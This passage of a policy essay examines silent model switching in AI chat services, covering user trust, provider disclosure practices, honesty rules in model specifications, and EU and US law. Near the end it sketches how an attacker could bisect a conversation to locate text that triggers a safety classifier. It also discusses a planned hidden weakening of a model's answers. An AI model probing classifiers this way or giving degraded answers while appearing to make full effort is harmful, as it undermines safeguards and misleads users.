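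Many protesters called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims with a clinical assessment and concluded that something other than empathy had changed.

### Losing confidence in the company's word

Users can lose trust even when the answers are good. A subscriber who discovers that GPT-5 has been answering in place of GPT-4o may feel deceived even if the advice was excellent. The doubt also spreads to unaffected answers, as it did with Anthropic's hidden weakening of Fable 5. Lambert's reaction to the reversal of that policy suggested that the doubt can outlast it.

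Users have few ways to check which model they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI providers and found that none published information that would let an outsider confirm that the model in service was the one described in its safety documents. None of the seven that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated version of the model it used. Users who can't verify a company's claims must depend on its honesty, so even one proven deception can seriously damage their trust.

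### Losing the ability to repeat one's work

For some users, consistent answers matter more than good ones. A teacher who grades half a class with one model and half with another treats the students unequally, even if the second model grades better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions on essay scoring, and the severity of the marks changed in all five. The changes followed no pattern, with agreement improving from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and falling from 4.5 to 4.6.

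Those were named versions, so disclosure doesn't prevent the problem, but with disclosure the teacher knows when to re-mark the first batch. Users of Mistral's chatbot had less information in September 2026, when the company moved accounts to a new interface. It announced the move but didn't say which model the new version used.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports daily tests of the chatbot that were already under way when the move happened. After the move, the chatbot's average score for presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92, and its comments became nearly three times as long. Its answers also varied less from one run to the next. That consistency might have made the service seem more dependable to a new user, but a researcher halfway through a project could no longer compare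 results from before and after the move.

### Why one silent change makes others believable

Wu cites research on Facebook's news feed showing that people infer what an invisible algorithm is doing from the results they see. Chatbot users who do this can easily mistake a chance bad answer for a sign that the service has switched models. Suppose the selected model answers 10% of requests badly and a cheaper one answers 20% badly. If a user thinks there is a 1% chance that the cheaper model is answering, one bad reply should raise that estimate to only about 2%, which gives little reason for suspicion.

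Suppose the company has just admitted to a silent switch, and a second user starts from 20% instead. The same bad reply raises the chance to 33%, and three in a row raise it to 67%, compared with about 7% for the first user. If the company has stopped switching, the second user is wrong but has reasoned sensibly from the company's past behavior. By this logic, a silent switch also makes later faults more damaging to the company, because users will read them as deliberate.

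Researchers can also be too quick to infer that a model has been changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on a fixed, dated version of GPT-4o that showed a clear effect in eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero effect in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that they had used the same procedure and model name, and called a silent update "the only plausible explanation". An update is plausible, but a fault in OpenAI's service or in the experiment's own software could also produce eight exact zeros.

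None of these studies measured how much users' suspicion rises after a company admits to a silent change. A survey could measure this by questioning the same people before and after such an admission and also showing them ordinary bad answers.

### The case against frequent notices

Klesel and Messer's result is the best evidence that notices have a downside, since low expectations alone seem to have made people think less of the same model. A company could reasonably worry that a notice after every harmless fallback would teach users to distrust good answers. But users are wrong to be less confident only when the replacement does the job equally well. A researcher whose difficult biology question goes from Fable 5 to Opus should probably check the answer more carefully, and won't know to do so without a notice.

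Notices might also increase trust in cheaper models. Platformer argued that people who see ordinary GPT-5 handle a complicated question well may choose it over a reasoning model next time. This is as plausible as the placebo effect, and the two could affect different people. Testing it would require following users for weeks, since they would need time to compare the label with the results.

*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) warns that labels telling people they are talking to an AI rather than a human can lose their effect as users get used to them. The same probably applies to model notices. Someone whose stored job title causes a fallback in every session would soon stop reading the notices, and might then miss an important one.

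In *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, Schmalbach (2026) proposes a "route receipt", a short record of how the service handled a request, including any fallback. Schmalbach expects most casual users never to open it and wants it to be easy to ignore. The proposal is based on argument, not user tests, but it answers much of the complaint about annoyance because users can open the receipt when they need it without being interrupted. The receipt would not be enough for users who don't know that a switch took place. For them, a short notice when the model changes and a plain label afterwards seem worth the small interruption.

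Anthropic objects that notifying users of a switch helps people probe its safeguards. This matters mainly for dangerous subjects, and much less when a service switches models to save money or because a user has reached a limit.

### What users do, rather than say

Reddit posts are a poor guide to how many people leave. Platformer quoted a user who called the GPT-5 launch a bait-and-switch and wrote "I'm done" in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes. The upvotes show that many people sympathised, but not that any of them cancelled a subscription.

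Only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. This could mean that few protesters intended to leave, but 28% of those who gave a reason for keeping the model said nothing else was equivalent. Lai also found few accounts of moving to another service, and suggests that people who saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o didn't believe they could take it elsewhere. People who did leave may also have stopped posting under the hashtag.

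Klesel and Messer recorded how many messages people sent. Those who had chosen the three-star model sent about as many as the others (a median of 4.5, compared with 4), despite being less satisfied. The sample was too small to rule out a real difference, but the result suggests that people may keep using a model even when they think less of it.

A rise in cancellations after a controversy could reflect a price change or a rival's new model, so cancellation records would be more informative if a company compared subscribers who had experienced a switch with similar subscribers who had not. Opt-out rates are also an imperfect measure of trust. Claude users can turn off automatic switching, but some who do may only want a chance to reword a flagged message, and many who leave it on may never have seen the setting.

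## What companies and laws require to be disclosed

A setting that turns off model switching helps only users who know that switching happens, and whether they know depends mostly on what the company tells them. No major law in the EU or the US requires a chat service to name the model behind each answer. But some laws limit what a company may hide, and European data protection law lets users ask what a company has inferred about them.

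### What the providers tell their users

Anthropic makes the fullest promise, which is to show a notice and label the answer after every fallback in its apps.

OpenAI promises to notify ChatGPT users when its safeguards against misuse temporarily restrict their usage, but makes no such promise about switching them to another model when they reach a thinking limit. On its page for company workspaces, OpenAI also says that users can contest a restriction and that it will restore their access if it finds no violation.

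OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a help page from July 2026, describes a delay while another check runs, after which ChatGPT may withhold the content. OpenAI tells users that a notice about these checks does not alone mean they have broken its rules. If ChatGPT repeatedly blocks a harmless request, the user can send support the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task. A programmer who keeps records could easily provide these details, but a student revising for a biology exam probably wouldn't.

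In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes seeing the message "GPT‑5 was used to respond to this message" while the menu still showed GPT-4o. If this is accurate, emotional routing was not always silent, although the notice gave no reason for the switch.

Signed-in users of Google's Gemini app can choose between Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro. Google tells subscribers who reach their limit that they can continue with Flash-Lite. In May 2026 it also promised more detailed usage breakdowns and notifications, 9to5Google reported.

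Antigravity, Google's coding program, discloses less. When Greg_Dogum posted *How can we verify which model Antigravity actually used* on Google's developer forum, the reply was that Antigravity does not label individual responses with the model that wrote them.

In 2025, the labels under some Perplexity answers named the wrong model. According to remio, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said that the company sometimes used fallback models on purpose, because of high demand, an error in the selected model or suspected fraud after prolonged heavy use. He said that only the incorrect labelling was a bug.

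Accurate labels are especially important because Perplexity's *What advanced AI models are included in my subscription* advises people to choose a model by trying their questions on several, and they can't compare models if the names are wrong. Perplexity has also had trouble explaining account-level limits. In May 2026, it told Android Authority (2026) that some people might have unknowingly bought invalid subscription codes from third parties, and that it was working to make the limits clearer to those affected.

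In 2025, Microsoft added an automatic mode called Smart to Copilot, and xAI added one called Auto to Grok. Both choose between a quick answer and longer reasoning. Perplexity has a similar mode called Best. People who select one of these modes have agreed to let the company choose, so a change of model does not override their decision. However, they cannot tell from the mode's name which model wrote a particular answer.

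| Service | Does it name the model that answered? | Does it announce a switch? | Does it give a reason? | Can the user refuse or appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude apps | Yes, after a fallback | Yes | It explains that the model switched, but does not promise to say which text caused it | Off switch, feedback button, and verification for some organisations |
| ChatGPT | The menu shows the selected model; OpenAI describes no label on each answer | It announces misuse restrictions; no promise of a notice at thinking limits | A reset time, when available | The user can wait or choose another model, and can contest restrictions through support |
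| Codex | Yes, in the log during the rerouting of early 2026 | Yes, by April 2026; it now shows a delay notice instead | It mentions additional safety checks | The user can wait for the selected model, and can contact support |
| Gemini | The menu shows the selected model | Google has promised more notifications about usage | Usage limits | The user can buy a higher limit |
| Perplexity | Yes, but wrongly in the 2025 dispute | Not in the 2025 dispute | Its chief executive gave reasons afterwards | Through customer support |

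### Anthropic's developer interface as a standard

Developers get much better records than people who use the apps. If a classifier blocks a request from a program built on Claude Fable 5, the program receives a normal response with a field called "stop_reason" set to "refusal", according to Anthropic. Other fields give the category and a short explanation that the program can display. In June 2026 the categories covered cybersecurity, biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The category and explanation can both be empty if the refusal fits no category.

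Nothing else happens unless the developer has set up a fallback by listing up to three other models, which Anthropic tries in order. The response then includes the name of the model that produced it and a record of every attempt.

In Anthropic's example, the record has one entry for Fable 5 with no output and another for Opus 4.8 with 264 tokens. Anthropic also bills from this record, so it has a reason to keep it accurate. A developer who saved the responses could tell months later which answers Opus wrote, and check or redo them.

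When Claude sends an answer in pieces as it writes, the first piece names Fable 5. If a classifier then interrupts the answer and Opus takes over, a program that reads only the first piece will record the wrong model. Fallback may fail if the second model is overloaded, in which case Anthropic returns the refusal, sometimes with the name of a model to try directly.

Users also can't tell from a category such as "bio" whether the classifier reacted to the request, a stored memory or the name of a connected tool. With the category alone, Mike Famulare, the scientist whose "hello!" triggered a fallback, would have known that the problem concerned biology but would still have had to guess which text caused it.

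OpenAI's API does not switch models for flagged cybersecurity requests. *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI's developer documentation from November 2026, instead describes an error with the code "cyber_policy".

OpenAI may then suspend access for the whole organisation. If the organisation gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may instead suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. A developer who needs access back before the seven-day suspension ends can appeal to support.

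Claude's consumer apps switch models by default. Most people would rather have an answer from Opus than an error message, while an unexpected change of model could break a developer's program or spoil an experiment. It is therefore reasonable for consumers and developers to have different defaults, but this doesn't explain why consumers should have poorer records. Anthropic already has to know which model wrote an answer to label it, so listing a user's past fallbacks, with their categories, would probably take little extra work.

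### Whether the companies' honesty rules apply to them

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for how their models should behave, including strict rules on honesty. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude may decline part of a task without explaining why. But it should not give a watered-down answer while pretending to do its best, which the constitution classes as a form of dishonesty.

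The behavior this honesty rule forbids closely resembles the hidden weakening that Anthropic planned for Fable 5 in June 2026 and abandoned after protests. But the rule governs what Claude decides to do. If Anthropic rewrites a request before Claude reads it, or alters the model's internal calculations, Claude can try its hardest and still give a worse answer. Claude would then have followed the rule, but the user would still be misled in the way the rule is meant to prevent.

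Anthropic's commitments in the constitution mainly concern how it treats Claude. They include no promise to users to keep the selected model at full strength, so Anthropic could argue that the June policy did not break the constitution. That argument would be technically sound but not very persuasive. The rule exists because users rely on answers that look like a full effort, and they rely on them just as much when the company caused the drop in quality.

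OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires the model to be explicit when it cannot carry out an instruction. OpenAI also says that people using its consumer products should have "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind the models' behaviour, and it commits to further transparency when it significantly adapts that behaviour.

Whether this covers a change of model is debatable. OpenAI gives system messages and local laws as examples of adaptations, and replacing GPT-4o with a stricter model changes the behaviour a user sees at least as much as a system message would. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product", which has other layers such as memory, monitoring and policy enforcement. OpenAI could argue that a router is one of those layers, and that each model behind it follows the rules separately.

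OpenAI has nevertheless used the Model Spec to justify routing. In a statement on emotional conversations, reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley wrote that the goal was "to always deliver answers aligned with our Model Spec". If OpenAI uses the document to justify a switch, it is fair to ask whether the switch also meets the document's promise of transparency. Naming the model only when a user asks does little to keep that promise.

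Neither document includes a procedure for users to complain that the company has violated it. Consumer law may provide one, because a company that breaks a public promise to customers can be liable for misleading them.

### What each law covers

The laws that seem most relevant were mostly written for other problems.

| Law | Must the service name the model for each answer? | Must the company explain an inferred attribute, such as an age estimate? |
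|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No | No |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | No | It must disclose the personal data it holds on request, and explain the logic of certain automated decisions |
| EU Directive 2019/770 on digital content and services | No, but it must announce some changes to the service | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | No, but it may not mislead users about the model | No |
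| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No |

### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Providers must give this information by the first interaction, so a single notice can satisfy the duty. Someone who opens ChatGPT already knows it is an AI system, whether GPT-6 Sol or a smaller model answers.

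Gausen and colleagues criticise this law and California's BOT Act for giving little guidance on how to disclose reliably in a live conversation. The BOT Act is also narrower than a general duty to disclose, because it only prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

Article 50 also requires organisations that use emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so the rule does not cover ChatGPT's emotional router when it infers distress from typed words.

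The Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation about them, but this is for regulators and businesses that build on the models, not for chat users. Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, for example in hiring or credit. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include answering ordinary questions in a chat app.

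### Profiling under the GDPR

The GDPR is more useful to someone who wants to know why an account gets different treatment. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their interests, reliability or behaviour. Estimating a user's age from their conversations fits this definition, and so would scoring how much Anthropic trusts an account, if the score relates to an identifiable person.

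Under Article 15, people can ask for a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and the company normally has a month to reply. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, says this right covers inferred data. A European user could therefore request a stored age estimate, a record of past flags or a trust score, even if the app doesn't display them. But if a classifier checks a message and the result isn't stored, the company has no result to provide. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected.

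The right to an explanation is narrower. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them "similarly significantly". The usual example is refusing someone a loan. Sending a request for a wedding speech to Opus is very unlikely to qualify. Age prediction is more likely to, because it changes the rules for every conversation and can lead to a request for identification, but a few limits on content may still not be significant enough.

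When Article 22 applies, the company must give meaningful information about the logic involved, and in most cases the person can ask for human review and contest the decision. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that providing a complicated formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

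When a service switches models based on a user's emotional state, a record that the user seems suicidal may count as health data, which the GDPR allows companies to process only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent. This requirement would matter most for notes that OpenAI carries from one conversation to the next. A classifier that checks a single message and keeps nothing still processes the data, but leaves users much less to discover or correct.

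### EU rules on changing a digital service

Under Article 19 of Directive 2019/770, a company can change a digital service during a contract only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it. The company must tell consumers clearly, and the change can't cost them extra. If the change harms their use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must give them reasonable notice in advance, and they can end the contract free of charge, normally within 30 days. They don't have this right to end the contract if the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost.

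Suppose someone has paid €240 for a year's subscription mainly to use one model, and the company removes that model after nine months. If the loss is more than minor, the subscriber could leave and recover the €60 paid for the remaining three months. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning in August 2025 is the clearest candidate for this rule so far, at least for European subscribers who depended on the model. OpenAI restored it for paying users within days, which would have weakened a later claim.

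Article 19 is harder to apply to a switch on a single message. If the contract and help pages described fallbacks before the user subscribed, the company can say the service has always worked that way. A new router is easier to call a modification if the company introduces it during a subscription, as OpenAI did with emotional routing. No court appears to have decided which switches count as modifications.

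The directive also requires a service to match its description in the contract and to perform as consumers can reasonably expect, given the company's public statements. A service that advertises a choice of models but often uses a different model from the one selected might fail that test. These rules also cover many free accounts, because the directive treats some uses of personal data like payment.

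### Deceptive practices in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and concerns something that matters to their decisions. Leaving out important information can be deceptive. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

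Under this test, a clearly labelled fallback carries little legal risk, much less than a falsely labelled one. If a subscriber pays extra to use Claude Sonnet through Perplexity and gets an answer from a cheaper model under Sonnet's name, the label is false whether a bug or a decision caused it. The company's intentions would still affect how seriously a regulator took the case.

Hidden weakening is different because the service still gives the correct model name. A regulator would have to argue that by selling access to Fable 5, Anthropic implied that users would get the model's normal effort, and that the exception mattered to them. Anthropic could respond that it disclosed the exception on page 13 of its system card, but two older cases about other products suggest that this disclosure might not have been enough.

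### AT&T's slowed data

In 2011 AT&T, an American phone company, began slowing the connections of customers who had bought "unlimited" mobile data after they used as little as two gigabytes in a month. The FTC sued the company over this in 2014. According to the FTC, speeds often fell by 80% to 90%, and AT&T had slowed the connections of at least 3.5 million customers more than 25 million times in total.

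AT&T argued that the FTC had no authority over it because it was a common carrier, a type of company that the Federal Communications Commission regulates. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2018. AT&T settled the following year for $60 million and agreed that whenever it advertised the speed or amount of its data, it would disclose any important restrictions prominently, not in fine print or behind a link.

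The closest equivalent in a chat service is a usage limit after which a smaller model answers. AT&T's customers still had a connection, just as these users still get replies, but the service was worse than advertised. The comparison favours OpenAI in one respect, because it offers free users "unlimited everyday text chats" and mentions the safeguards against abuse in the same sentence. A help-page warning that another model "may" take over at a thinking limit looks more like the fine print in AT&T's case, especially if the app shows nothing when the switch happens.

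The settlement binds only AT&T and doesn't establish that every service must announce every reduction in quality. AT&T had also made a specific promise. A company that sold access to "our best available model" could more easily switch models without breaking its promise than one that sold access to a named model.

### Apple's slowed phones

Apple's case is closer to hidden weakening, because customers kept the same phone. In January 2017 Apple released an iPhone update that slowed some older phones when their batteries could no longer supply enough power. Apple said the update was meant to stop the phones from shutting down unexpectedly, but it did not clearly tell owners that their phones might become slower.

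In December 2017 John Poole of Primate Labs, which makes speed-testing software, published an analysis of many test results. After the updates, phones of the same model clustered around several lower speeds, a pattern that ordinary wear could not easily explain. Apple then confirmed that the updates had slowed phones, apologised and cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29. Some owners had presumably bought a new phone when a new battery would have solved the problem.

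Apple agreed in 2020 to pay up to $500 million to settle a class action and $113 million to settle with more than 30 US states, without admitting wrongdoing. The states' settlement also required Apple to give customers truthful information about battery health and performance. France's consumer protection authority announced a €25 million fine against Apple the same year for a misleading omission.

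Apple's slowdown had a defensible purpose, since most people would prefer a slow phone to one that switches itself off. Similarly, many might accept a cautious model in a conversation about suicide. Apple got into trouble mainly because owners did not know about the slowdown and so could not choose a remedy. It later added a screen that showed the battery's condition and whether the phone was limiting its speed, and let owners turn the limit off.

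Chat services would be harder to investigate in this way because two people who ask a model the same question will normally get different answers, whereas Poole could compare thousands of speed measurements from identical phones. Companies also can't always let users turn off a safety measure. But a screen that tells users when a limit applies and what they can do about it would work as well for a model as for a battery.

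### The California and New York laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a report covering its intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

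The information describes a model as a whole. Reports on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 could both be accurate even if a user didn't know that the service had switched them from Fable to Opus. SB 53 therefore does little to help outsiders confirm that the model answering them is the one described in the safety documents, a gap that Abraham and Bucknall identified.

One part of SB 53 could apply indirectly to switching, because it prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a company carries out its published safety framework. If a company wrote in its framework that it passed dangerous biology requests to a weaker model, but didn't do so, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This would protect the public against missing safeguards, but it wouldn't help the nurse whose harmless question triggered a safeguard.

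New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it closer to California's SB 53. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which New York requires within 72 hours. Neither law addresses individual answers.

California's consumer privacy law gives residents a better chance of finding out what a company has inferred about them. Residents can request the personal information a company has collected about them, and the law's definition of personal information includes inferences drawn to build a profile of someone. This right is similar to the GDPR's right of access, but it doesn't entitle residents to be told why a particular message went to another model.

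### How much a notice can safely reveal

Proposals for fuller disclosure mostly contain the same few measures. Greg_Dogum wanted Google to label each Antigravity response with the model that produced it, show a banner with the reason for any fallback, and provide a reference number for investigating problems. Greg_Dogum's proposal would also let people who compare models lock their selection. Schmalbach's "route receipt" would keep a similar record without interrupting the conversation.

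Gausen and colleagues favour another way of telling people they are dealing with AI, which is to require the system to say so when asked. They argue that behaviour trained into a model is more likely than a label to remain when a business builds the AI into its own product, because the business can remove a label. In their tests, however, models disclosed that they were AI much less often when playing a role, and almost never under some instructions to hide it.

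This argument is weaker for a consumer app whose owner controls both the model and the screen. No outside business can remove the labels that OpenAI and Anthropic put in their own apps. A model may also be able to identify itself as an AI but not identify its version, so the app can report the version more reliably than the model can.

The security objection is stronger for some details than for others. Naming the model reveals that a classifier stopped the request, which helps an attacker somewhat, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted that risk in their coding products. Revealing the exact words that triggered the classifier, or how close the request came to the threshold, would help an attacker much more.

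Telling users where the trigger was, for example in memory, a connected file or the latest message, would help attackers less. Suppose a conversation includes 16 pieces of text, one of which reliably triggers the classifier. An attacker can remove half of them, see whether the fallback still happens, and repeat the test on the half that contains the trigger, finding the right piece in four tests. If the location is withheld, the attacker has to run those four tests and risk each flag counting against the account. An ordinary user is unlikely to think of this experiment and could spend weeks rewording innocent messages when the cause is a line in memory.

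A notice that said "This switch was triggered by saved memory" would therefore help honest users a lot, with a fairly small loss of security. It would need some exceptions. For example, if the trigger is a file someone else shared, even naming the file might help that person test what the classifier catches.

Companies have the strongest case for secrecy about account trust signals. If Anthropic announced that accounts over six months old got more lenient treatment, criminals could open accounts and wait, or buy old ones. But the company could tell a user that account history contributed to a switch without listing the signals. It could also offer a review by someone who can see the signals and correct a mistaken flag without telling the user exactly what caused it. OpenAI already requires human review before it suspends an individual user of another company's product, and courts in GDPR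 cases can examine trade secrets that the person bringing the case does not see.
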